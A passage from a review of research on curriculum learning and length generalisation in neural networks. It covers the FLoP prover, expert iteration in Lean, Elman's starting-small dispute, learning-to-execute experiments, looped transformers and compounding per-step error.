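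A second fault was that FLoP's description of formulas ignored the order of a function's arguments, so A = B and B = A looked identical even though they require different moves. To address this, Zombori and colleagues added argument order and the preceding move to the description.

Giving FLoP a suitable proof helped much more than leaving it to find its own. With one proof, of 1 · 1 · 1 + 1 = 1 · 1 + 0 + 1, the 2019 system solved 37% of the test problems, though this figure comes from a single run. For the 2021 version, Zombori and colleagues chose harder training problems in the hope that shortcuts would not work on them. A 113-step proof of

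1 · 2 + 1 + 1 = (1 + 1) · 1 · 2

gave a success rate of 32%. Adding a 108-step proof of

(1 + 1 + 1) · 2 = 2 · 1 + 2 + 2

raised it to 67%, and the average length of the proofs FLoP found went up from 566 steps to 1,864.

In both equations, one side is a sum and the other a product, so a prover can't begin by matching the parts of the two sides. That may be why the pair worked so well, although the first proof alone did no better than the easier one from 2019. Zombori and colleagues chose these problems after trying various training sets, so the 67% may somewhat overstate the method's performance. The prover learned the wrong method from the easiest problems in this set, so the easiest problems are not always the best training material.

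### Copying a proof instead of practising it

In 2019, Zombori and colleagues compared the reverse curriculum with imitation learning, which copies the proof step by step. They used two training proofs for the two-number problems and three for the three-operator problems. They also wrote versions of the proofs that were still valid but had a few unnecessary steps.

| Training proofs | Two numbers: copying | Two numbers: curriculum | Three operators: copying | Three operators: curriculum |
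|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 98% | 100% | 85% | 76% |
| One or two extra steps each | 100% | 98% | 74% | 71% |
| Two to four extra steps each | 52% | 98% | 59% | 76% |

With clean proofs, copying was about as good as the curriculum on the first set and better on the second, but a few superfluous steps were enough to make copying work badly. After copying the most padded proofs, the policy still solved about half of the two-number problems, but these were mostly problems with short proofs. The proofs it found averaged 54 steps, compared with 340 for the curriculum. The curriculum rewards any complete proof, so a policy can leave out useless steps without losing reward, and FLoP got back to the original short proofs.

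The 2021 version reprints the curriculum's 76% for three-operator problems next to its new headline figure of 99%. The 76% comes from the older experiments, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the benefit of training on one proof instead of three.

### What the curriculum contributed

FLoP's curriculum moved the starting point within a proof, but the problems never got bigger during training. The study therefore does not show that ordering problems by length caused FLoP's progress from very short proofs to very long ones. The 2019 version mentions ordering problems by difficulty only as an idea for later work, with the warning that it would require guessing a problem's difficulty before having a proof of it.

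The results for copying are strong evidence that no curriculum was necessary. A policy that had only copied three short proofs solved 85% of the three-operator problems. The successful methods all used a problem set in which one procedure works at every size, a proof that shows the procedure clearly, and a description of the goals that changes little as the proofs get longer.

The best evidence on whether the reverse curriculum helped comes from the 2019 experiments without given proofs, which ran the same training problems with and without the curriculum. FLoP solved 100% of two-number problems either way. On three-operator problems, the curriculum raised the success rate from 46% to 75% and the average length of the proofs FLoP found from 88 steps to 255, so here practising from the end of a proof improved generalisation to longer ones. On problems with expressions on both sides, it lowered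 the success rate from 47% to 3%. The curriculum made the policy learn its stored proofs more thoroughly, which helped only if those proofs were worth learning.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues made the same comparison on the logic theorems, again without giving FLoP any proofs. Averaged over two runs, FLoP found proofs during training for 24% of one group with the curriculum and 23% without it, and for 51% and 45% of the other group. A small gain is about what one would expect, because a reverse curriculum can't start on a problem until FLoP has proved it once, and after that it can only make the proof easier to learn from.

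Neither version includes the most informative comparison, which would give FLoP the proof of 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 and train two copies, one with a starting point that moves backwards from the end of the proof and one that always starts at the beginning. FLoP can find such short proofs by exploration, so both copies would probably learn to solve the training problem. The difference between them on longer problems would then measure what the moving start adds. This comparison would have needed more computing time. The 2019 experiments already used about 2.5 million processor-core hours in all, yet a few of the scores come from one or two runs.

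### Letting the prover find its own order

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) varied the problems instead of the starting points. Its prover was a language model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A program that learns chess by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover faced with a theorem that is too hard isn't given easier versions to practise on. Polu and colleagues therefore supplied a large collection of theorem statements of varied difficulty, covering the new material they wanted the model to learn, most of them without proofs.

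The training method is called expert iteration. In each round, the model searches for a proof of every statement in the collection, then trains on the proofs it finds. The improved model starts the next round. Nobody has to sort the statements by difficulty. At first the model can prove only the easy ones, so it learns from those, and each round may enable it to prove slightly harder ones.

To test this, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones, up to six levels deep. It produced 5,600 statements, 800 at each depth from zero to six. They gave the model proofs of 100 other inequalities at depth one and none at greater depths. Expert iteration eventually proved six of the statements at depth six. Without retraining between rounds, the initial model proved none of them, however many attempts it had.

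Six out of 800 is less than 1%, but the initial model found no proofs at depth six to learn from, so the result is evidence that training extended what the model could prove. The shallower inequalities may not account for all of the improvement, because the model was also learning from about 25,000 theorems in Lean's main library.

The benefit was smaller on problems written by people. Polu and colleagues added 327 statements, mostly textbook exercises for mathematics competitions. The model eventually proved 100 of them. They then tested it on 244 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. It solved 36.6%, compared with 35.2% after expert iteration on the library alone, a difference of three or four problems. On a second set of 244, it solved 47.3%, compared with 44.1%.

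In these experiments, the model progressed from easier theorems to harder ones, but harder theorems need not have longer proofs. During expert iteration on the library, the share of theorems the model could prove rose from 68% to 76%, while the average proof length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. A single step in Lean can call a powerful procedure that replaces many small steps, so a better prover often needs fewer of them. FLoP had to write out every use of every rule, so its proofs had to get longer as the numbers in the problems got larger.

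Polu and colleagues thought their model's main weakness was that it could not chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. By late 2026, AI had far exceeded that limit. Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of that hypothesis. The proof was found with AI and is 17 million lines long.

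## Early neural-network experiments that lengthened the training examples

In the 1990s, decades before anyone built a prover like FLoP, researchers were already training neural networks on short examples first and longer ones later. Most of the experiments from the 1990s and 2010s used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers have since largely replaced them. The networks had between about 7,000 and a few million parameters, while even a small language model now has a billion. Their scores no longer matter much, but the experiments still help explain why some easy-first schedules worked and others did worse than no schedule.

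### The dispute over starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language resembling English. Some sentences contained relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to retain information about "boys" across the clause in between.

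The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% over the next four. After five passes through each phase, the network predicted well, even on new sentences.

Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried keeping the language the same while the network's memory grew. At first he wiped its memory after every third or fourth word, so it could learn only from short stretches of text. He then lengthened the stretches until he no longer wiped the memory at all. The first phase took 12 passes through the training data instead of five, but the final result was just as good. Elman suggested that a child's limited memory might help with learning language in the same way.

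He argued that complex sentences allow a network too many wrong solutions that work most of the time. A network trained on simple sentences can learn about nouns, verbs, and singular and plural without the complication of relative clauses. Once it has learned these, fewer wrong solutions remain.

The same paper describes a task where starting small hurts learning. The network has to output 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. If the trainer withholds the case of two 1s until late in training, the network learns to output 1 whenever either input is 1, which is correct for the other three cases. The network usually can't unlearn this rule once the fourth case is added.

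Elman traced this rigidity to the learning rule. The size of an update depends on the error multiplied by the slope of the unit's S-shaped response curve. The slope is 0.25 when the unit's output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the output is 0.99, so the same error produces an update about 25 times smaller at 0.99. A different measure of error removes this problem for the output units, but not for the units inside the network.

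Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit of starting small and could not. They used a network of the same size and a similar grammar, but added rules about meaning, such as that only people can walk a dog. Some networks trained on a mixture with 75% complex sentences from the start. Others began with simple sentences and reached that mixture after 15 passes. Both groups trained for 26 passes, so the networks that started with simple sentences saw fewer complex ones. In 240 runs on six versions of the language, starting with simple sentences was never better and was usually worse.

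Rohde and Plaut found one exception, in a language where every sentence had a relative clause unconnected to the rest of the sentence. There, starting with simple sentences reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064. The network had to remember information while reading words unrelated to it. They accepted that easy-first training might be necessary for such tasks, but thought these tasks were unlike natural language. Krueger's 12-AX task also requires remembering a digit across unrelated letters, which may be why shaping helped there.

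Elman's training settings may have caused his network's original failure. When Rohde and Plaut used similar settings, their networks had more than 20 times the error they had with better settings, regardless of sentence order. But their networks still learned better when they started with the full language, so the settings don't explain why Elman's network succeeded when he trained it in stages. Elman had repeated both the failure and the success several times.

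Rohde and Plaut (1999) found in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* that limited memory was also unnecessary. Starting with simple sentences and limiting memory both hindered learning as the language became more like English. They argued that a recurrent network learns short-range patterns first anyway, then builds longer-range ones on them. If it sees only simple sentences at first, it may represent them inefficiently and have to reorganise those representations later.

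### Curriculum learning gets its name

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the method its name and a formal definition. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z from the full training data. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the learner draws it with probability

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z),

where W is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights favour easy examples at first. No weight may ever fall, and all of them equal 1 at the end. The variety of the examples, measured by entropy, must also increase. Easy examples therefore become a smaller share of the training data but never disappear from it.

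Bengio and colleagues proposed that a curriculum could improve a network's final performance as well as speed up its training. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape, with training as a walk downhill that may end in a shallow valley. Some optimisation methods first smooth the landscape, so that only the largest valleys remain, and then gradually restore the detail. They suggested that starting with easy examples smooths the landscape in a similar way.

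In Bengio and colleagues' main experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy images showed only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent the first 128 of up to 256 training passes on these. A network that trained on both sets of images from the start did significantly worse, so including the easy images was not enough by itself. Bengio and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the network without a curriculum, which makes the result more convincing. However, recognising a shape has no meaningful solution length, so the experiment did not test a curriculum from short solutions to longer ones.

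In *Curriculum Learning for Handwritten Text Line Recognition*, Louradour and Kermorvant (2013) proposed starting the training of handwriting-recognition networks with short sequences, because training on full lines of text took a long time.

### Programs with longer numbers and more operations

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to predict what short programs would print. One program sets a variable to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and prints 25,011. The network, an LSTM like Krueger's, read each program one character at a time and had to learn even what the digits and the plus sign meant.

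Two settings controlled the difficulty. "Length" was the number of digits in the program's numbers, and "nesting" was the number of times the program combined operations such as addition, loops and if-statements. Zaremba and Sutskever compared four ways of choosing the training programs:

- **No curriculum:** every program has the full length and nesting.
- **Naive:** training starts with one-digit numbers and a nesting of 1. When progress stops, the numbers get one digit longer. At full length, nesting increases by one and the numbers go back to one digit.
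- **Mixed:** each program has a random length and nesting, up to the maximum.
- **Combined:** some programs come from the naive schedule and the others from the mixed one.

The naive schedule sometimes did worse than no curriculum, while the combined schedule did best of the four at every pairing of length and nesting tested. In a separate test on adding two nine-digit numbers, the combined schedule reached 99% accuracy, far ahead of the naive one. A third test asked the network to repeat a string of 5 to 65 digits from memory. In that test, the mixed and combined schedules always beat the naive schedule and no curriculum, but the combined schedule did not always beat the mixed one.

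The 99% figure counts single characters, so it overstates how often the network got a whole answer right. Before predicting each digit, the network received the correct earlier digits, even if it had got them wrong. If mistakes are independent, 99% accuracy per digit gives a completely correct ten-digit answer about 90% of the time. A wrong answer can also earn partial credit. For 5,997 − 738, which is 5,259, the network trained with the combined schedule answered 5,229, which has three of the four digits right.

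Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that a network could score well with shortcuts, such as adding each column and ignoring the carries. They did not know how close their network had come to real addition. The test programs were no longer than the training programs, so the experiments did not test length generalisation.

### Why the naive schedule could do worse than none

Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation is based on how the network uses its memory. To add two five-digit numbers, the network has to store at least five digits before it starts to answer. If it has only been trained on numbers up to that length, leaving memory free has no benefit, and spreading the five digits over its whole memory makes them easier to recall accurately. When six-digit numbers are introduced, the network has to compress what it stores to make room. This may be harder than learning to store six digits from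 the beginning.

Including a few long examples early in training would prevent this, because a network that sometimes has to add nine-digit numbers can't use all its memory for five-digit ones. It can still learn what addition is from the short examples. Rohde and Plaut had suspected a similar need for reorganisation. But Zaremba and Sutskever did not look inside their networks to check this explanation, so it remained a plausible guess.

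The mixed schedule is a better control than no curriculum for measuring the effect of order, because it includes easy programs. The combined schedule did better than the mixed one on programs, which suggests that gradually increasing the difficulty helps more than only mixing easy and hard examples. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the two schedules use different proportions of each difficulty, and training time depended on how long a network kept improving.

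### Learning to move along a tape

In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) gave a network a tape of symbols to read. At each step, the network chose whether to move its reading head left, right or not at all, and whether to write the next symbol of its answer. In some tasks it also had a memory tape. The network learned the moves by reinforcement learning, because a choice between left and right can't be adjusted by a small amount. The tasks included copying a sequence, reversing it, and copying it two or three times.

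Without a curriculum, the network could solve these tasks only for sequences of about five symbols. Every task it could learn took fewer than 20,000 updates, and more training did not help with the others. A wrong move puts the head over the wrong symbol, so a long task probably gave an untrained network little useful feedback.

With a curriculum, the level C went up by one whenever the average error per symbol fell below 0.2. The lengths of the training sequences came from three sources:

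- 65% were slightly longer than C. Half of these were one symbol longer, a quarter were two longer, and so on.
- 25% had a random length between 1 and slightly more than C.
- 10% had a random length from the whole range, up to the longest.

Training included long sequences from the start, and the curriculum was much less effective without them. Increases in C also had to be at least 100 updates apart, because training consistently failed when C rose too quickly.

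This is good evidence that the network could handle long sequences. But the experiment had no run that trained on all lengths in random order, so the benefit may have come from including short sequences rather than from increasing the length gradually. Even with the curriculum, a network that used a standard LSTM to choose the moves learned only two of the five tasks. It learned the other three only after Zaremba and Sutskever added a direct route for copying symbols from the input to the output. Sorting and adding long numbers remained too difficult.

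### Forgetting short tasks and unlearning habits

In *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning*, Collier and Beel (2018) tested six schedules on LSTMs, running each ten times. Two had no curriculum. One trained only on the hardest level of the task, and the other, "uniform", drew equally from all levels. "Naive" used only the current level. "Look Back" took 10% of its examples from earlier levels, while "Look Back and Forward" took 20% from all levels. The sixth, "Prediction Gain", automatically favoured the levels where training on an example reduced the error most.

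The best schedule depended on the task:

- **Copying up to 32 items:** training only on the longest sequences was fastest, by a factor of 2.2, so the network did not need a curriculum.
- **Copying up to 13 items up to 13 times:** training only on the hardest version failed in the time allowed. The naive, Look Back, and Look Back and Forward schedules all succeeded, 3.5 times faster than the uniform one.
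- **Finding an item in a list and giving the next one:** only Prediction Gain succeeded.

The repeated-copying result favours a gradual increase in difficulty over random order, but the task has 169 combinations of length and repeats, so the network rarely trained on the hardest one under the uniform schedule. Part of the gradual schedule's advantage may come from more training on that combination.

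The copying task also showed that a network can badly forget how to handle shorter sequences as it trains on longer ones. Under the naive schedule, the network made some progress on 32-item sequences but did hardly better than chance over all lengths. Each update on the new examples changes parameters that the earlier skills also depend on, without preserving those skills. If the network had learned one copying procedure to repeat for each item, it would presumably still have been able to copy short sequences after practising long ones. Forgetting doesn't matter much if the only aim is to solve the longest problems. Otherwise, the remedy is to keep some short examples in the training data.

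A network needs some long examples early on to avoid forming habits that suit only short problems. Keeping old examples does not prevent those habits. Look Back and Forward progressed much faster than Look Back on simple copying, as expected from Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation. But the two took about the same time on the hardest version of repeated copying, so early long examples are not always necessary. The comparison is also slightly unfair, since Look Back and Forward drew twice as many examples from outside the current level.

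No schedule consistently improved performance on sequences longer than those in training. None of the networks trained on sequences of up to 32 items could copy a sequence of 40.

### A large test on images

By 2020, the evidence for curricula still came largely from small experiments with different tasks and schedules. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers on four collections of photographs to compare many schedules on the same tasks. They found no benefit from easy-first order in standard training. They also found that networks learn examples in a consistent order even without a curriculum, which they called an implicit curriculum. This resembles Rohde and Plaut's claim that networks learn simple patterns first without help, and it may be one reason imposing an order adds so little.

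Easy-first order did help when some of the training labels were wrong. This fits an earlier experiment by Bengio and colleagues, in which leaving out misleading examples reduced a simple classifier's error from 17.1% to 16.3%. A mislabelled photograph is likely to look difficult, so an easy-first schedule tends to postpone it.

Wu and colleagues limited the variety of tasks so that they could test many schedules, and they warned against applying their conclusions to very different tasks. Collier and Beel's repeated copying is one such task, because the network has to produce up to 169 items in the right order and fails if it trains only on the hardest version.

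## Tests of models on problems longer than their training examples

Collier and Beel's networks could not copy sequences longer than those in training. Researchers have since run many more such tests, mostly on transformers. Few of these tests compare different training orders, so they are weak evidence about the effects of ordering. But they show what a model needs, besides short examples, to solve longer problems.

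### How transformers handle order and length

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token collect information from the tokens before it. The model scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average.

An average doesn't depend on order, so most transformers add an encoding of position. Jelassi and colleagues showed with sums that an absolute encoding leaves the extra positions of a longer problem with untrained labels. Later designs avoid this. *Position Coupling* gives digits with the same place value the same label, so that units line up with units. A periodic encoding repeats a short series of labels. Some transformers have no position encoding, because each token attends only to the text up to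 that point, and the amount of that text gives some information about the token's position. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, object that many such changes suit a particular task and may not carry over to general-purpose language models.

The fixed number of layers is another obstacle, because it limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it answers. Writing out a chain of thought gets around this limit, because each intermediate result goes back in as input. Recurrent networks don't have this limit, because they update their memory once for every item they read.

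### The standard test

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical design. It trains models on problems of length below 20 and tests them at lengths of 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60. In binary addition, length is the number of digits in each number, and in copying it is the number of symbols. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right. Other studies test at a fixed multiple of the longest training length, often double.

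Many of the tests involve state tracking. Suppose five people each hold a ball of a different colour and then swap balls in pairs, many times. To say who ends up with which ball, a solver has to apply every swap in order. Each swap is easy, but a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. Parity is the simplest case, in which each 1 in the input switches the state between odd and even. Every position counts, unlike in Cornacchia and Mossel's version, so the difficulty is tracking the state accurately over a long sequence.

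### Running totals

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 200,000 training runs on state tracking for *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. In the main task, the model adds a sequence of numbers modulo m. With m = 5 and the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The maximum training length was 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, and m ranged from 2 (parity) to 100.

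Some models learned to output only the final total. Others learned to write all the running totals after reading the whole sequence, as in ordinary chain of thought, or to write each total next to the number that produced it. The training sequences were all of the maximum length, a uniform mixture of lengths, or ordered "short-to-long". The short-to-long order used all the available two-number sequences before moving on to three-number sequences, and so on.

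The table shows accuracy on parity sequences of up to twice the training length, for models trained on a uniform mixture of sequences of up to 20 numbers. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense state-space model is a recurrent network in which each input selects a matrix that multiplies the memory.

| Model | Final total only | Totals written afterwards | Totals written alongside |
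|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dense state-space model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At twice the training length, the transformer stayed close to chance for every modulus, mixture of lengths and form of answer. When trained on final totals alone, it could not learn even 20-number parity, so its failure on longer sequences was to be expected. When trained on running totals, it learned parity at the training lengths but did not generalise to longer sequences. The recurrent networks generalised almost perfectly when trained on running totals, but with final totals alone they did so mainly when the modulus was small.

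Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the sequence each network can access. A recurrent network has only its current memory and the next number, so it has to update the total immediately, and the same update works at any length. A transformer can access the whole sequence and can compute the total in a way that works at only one length. Recurrent networks fail when they write the totals afterwards because they would have to store the entire sequence first.

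The transformer in this study was based on GPT-2, which uses absolute position embeddings, so this test can't show how much of the failure came from untrained embeddings and how much from attention itself.

The amount of training data the models needed gives further evidence that transformers learn each length separately. To learn addition modulo 5 with a chain of thought, a single transformer for all lengths needed about three and a half times as many examples as separate transformers for each length combined. The recurrent networks needed far fewer examples to learn all lengths together than to learn them separately, except when they had to write the totals afterwards.

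The study describes short-to-long and uniform sampling as differing only in order, but when training sets are small, they also contain different examples. An LSTM learning parity from final totals, with lengths up to 30, needed 54 examples from the uniform mixture and 16 from the short-to-long set. All 16 had only two to four symbols, so the LSTM may have needed fewer examples because the sequences were short rather than because short sequences came first.

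Training on short sequences barely prepared the transformer for longer ones. On parity sequences of up to ten symbols, it needed 824 examples, ordered from short to long, to learn to write the totals after the sequence. Only 1,020 of these sequences are shorter than ten symbols, and the experiment held back up to a fifth of them for validation, so the transformer had to train on nearly all the shorter sequences, and apparently a few of length ten, before it could handle that length. The LSTM needed seven examples when the totals were written alongside the sequence.

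The dense state-space model generalised furthest. With m = 100, there are 100 million sequences of four numbers, and no training set had more than 16 million examples, so short-to-long training can't have gone past length four. When its training also included the totals, the model still got a perfect score on the test with up to 40 numbers, while the LSTM scored 0.05.

### Repeating the same layers

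In the 2010s, recurrent models were already doing well on problems longer than their training examples. *DART* (2026) cites the Neural Turing Machine, which could copy sequences much longer than those in training, and the Neural GPU, which could add and multiply numbers much longer than it had trained on. Both tied the amount of computation to the length of the input. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) removed this link by applying one block of layers repeatedly and allowing more repetitions for harder problems.

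One task was to mark, at every position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks got between 25% and 35% of 40-bit strings completely right with about the same number of repetitions as in training, and over 90% with more repetitions. Ordinary networks of similar depth stayed below 25%. In mazes, networks trained on a 9-by-9 grid with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes, and over 70% with five extra repetitions. These gains required no further training, though the test problems were only modestly larger than the training ones.

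Running a recurrent network for too many repetitions could ruin a correct answer, which Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To prevent this, they gave the network a fresh copy of the problem at every repetition and trained it not to rely on how many repetitions had come before.

A looped transformer applies the same idea to attention. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary transformers on the ball-swapping task with 2 to 10 swaps. The looped models used one repetition per swap. The table shows how often the models got all five balls right on longer problems.

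| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer, no position encoding | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, one layer, absolute encoding | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Looped, four wider layers, no position encoding | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 7 layers, no position encoding | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Looping helped a great deal, but an absolute encoding removed most of the benefit. Writing each swap as a short sentence of several tokens, instead of a single token, also removed most of it. With these sentences, the one-layer looped model either failed to learn the training problems or learned them but scored 0.3% on problems with 11 to 19 swaps. Beyond 40 swaps, even the best models were near chance.

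Jung and colleagues used a curriculum that raised the maximum problem length from two swaps to ten over the first 8,000 of 100,000 updates. Every model had the same curriculum, so it can't explain the differences between them, and the study doesn't show whether it helped.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on sequences of 256 ball swaps for a design that also passes information from one token to the next, against 0.85% for an ordinary transformer. Guessing would score about 0.8%, because five balls can be arranged in 120 ways. The same family of models stayed near the guessing rate when each move could rearrange all five balls at once, and its accuracy at addition fell on numbers longer than the eight digits it had trained on.

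In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) converted a small language model into a looped one and trained it on the ball-swapping task with at most 32 moves. At 512 moves, it got all five balls right 95.5% of the time on average, though the result varied between training runs. The same language model, trained instead to write out every intermediate state, was perfect at the training lengths but at chance by 256 moves.

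The method trains the k-th repetition to give the state after k moves. Training every repetition to give the final answer would reward shortcuts, because in the early repetitions the network has not yet done enough computation to work it out. The method also rescales the network's internal numbers after each repetition, because small changes in their size build up over hundreds of repetitions. In a related task with training on up to 16 moves, the method still worked at 16 times the training length, the longest tested. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell halfway to chance before 2.2 times the training length.

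The method needs the intermediate states as training targets, which are easy to generate for swaps but rarely available for other tasks. Wang and colleagues instead used the model's own answers to shorter problems. The first ten moves of a long problem, for example, form a ten-move problem, so the model's answer to it can serve as the target for the tenth repetition on the full problem. A model trained this way on up to 16 moves, given only final answers, gave the right answer for a single ball 85% of the time at 256 moves, compared with 20% for guessing.

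### Training for too long

Length generalisation can also get worse as training continues. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking the parameters slightly, scores on a set of retrieval tests peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 updates and then declined. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 updates and was 55% higher, but the score had dropped to almost half of that peak by the end of training.

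Dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, slowed the decline when applied after normalisation, a step that divides the values by their root mean square. Dropout normally comes before this step. Suppose there are two values, both 1. Dropout at a rate of one half might remove one and double the other, giving 2 and 0, so the average is still 1. Normalisation then divides both by about 1.41, and the average falls to 0.71. At test time there is no dropout, and the average stays at 1. The later layers therefore train on values with a smaller average than those they receive at test time. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this mismatch.

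With that change, Vasylenko and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000-token texts, and it then found a hidden fact in a 256,000-token text every time. After the same training without dropout, the model's success rate was 0% on 8,000-token texts. The change also lowered the model's score on a wider set of tests at the training length, from 83.5 to 74.1.

Most of these tests measure longer texts rather than longer solutions. Copying is an exception, because the answer grows with the input. Mamba2, a recurrent model, copied strings of length 150 correctly 33% of the time after training with weight decay, 43% without it, and 62% with dropout after normalisation. However, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* had found that dropout badly hurt addition of longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues suspect that those models had dropout in the wrong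 place, but did not test addition. If the effect extends to longer solutions, a curriculum that keeps a model on short problems until it solves them perfectly could make longer ones harder to solve.

### Compounding error

Even a model that has learned the right procedure will sometimes make a slip. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any error is fatal, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. This is why 99% accuracy per step gave only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps in the case of Ran-Milo and colleagues' chains. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

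H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks negligible on short problems can therefore make solutions ten times as long feasible. In 2023, Yann LeCun used the same calculation to argue that models which write one token at a time were doomed.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, which is often too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because the models became less accurate as the conversation grew. When they inserted wrong totals into earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further, so mistakes made new mistakes more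 likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering.

In other cases the formula underestimates accuracy. A model may notice and correct an error, or errors may cancel out. In parity, two wrong switches leave the answer right, so a model with 99% accuracy per step gives the correct final answer to a 100-step problem about 57% of the time, not 37%. Errors may also cluster in certain problems. If a model is perfect on nine problems out of ten and 90% accurate per step on the tenth, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it solves about 90% of 100-step problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy, which would be hard to explain if every long answer were equally likely to contain a fatal error.

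The calculation is most useful for long, mechanical procedures in which every step matters and the model can't go back. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models do badly on such tasks even when each step is simple, and argues that they need to break the task into parts.

### Long reasoning in short segments

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, ran this kind of test with Sudoku. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that fills in cells until it reaches a contradiction, then goes back and tries another number. Some models wrote out the entire search as one chain of thought. Others wrote 512 tokens, then summarized the current state of the search and continued from the summary alone.

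The models that wrote one long chain failed on puzzles that needed much longer searches than those in training. The best model with summaries trained on puzzles whose searches took up to 4,096 tokens, or about eight segments. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took one million to nine million tokens each, or very roughly 2,000 to 18,000 segments.

This is a very large increase in solution length, but an easier kind of generalisation than adding longer numbers. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so a summary of the search stays about the same size however long the search runs. The model repeats the same short task many more times, but never has to read a text longer than those in training or use a position label it hasn't practised. The approach should work less well when the state grows, as it does in multiplying longer numbers.

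Errors can still compound over a long solution. If any wrong token made the solution fail, solving 92% of million-token puzzles would require an error rate of about one in 12 million tokens. Either the model made errors that rarely, or some of its errors did no harm.

### Training on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues combined length generalisation with a length curriculum. A model that has mastered 16-digit addition can often add 17-digit numbers. They had the model answer 50,000 such problems, added its answers to the training set without checking them, and trained it further. They then repeated the process with 18 digits, and so on. The model was a small transformer with no position encoding, and it wrote numbers with the units first so that it could carry as it went. It reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy. A model trained in the same way to copy strings started with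 up to 10 digits and ended up copying strings of more than 120.

By the end, the training set contained 100-digit problems, so the final score does not measure length generalisation in the strict sense. But the model received correct answers only for problems of 16 digits or fewer. It reached longer problems by generalising one digit further in each round. Jelassi and colleagues had given their models fifty correct long examples, whereas this model produced its own.

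The order of the problems matters more here than in most curricula because it determines whether the training answers are right. If the problems get longer too quickly, the model answers many of them wrongly and then trains on those wrong answers. Its next round of answers is worse, and the errors can build up until performance collapses. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It happened with numbers written in the normal order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the digits after it.

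Two simple filters kept the errors down, and neither required knowing the correct answers:

- **Length:** wrong answers are often too short, because the model has left out a digit or a step. Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started with up to 10 digits in the normal order stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.
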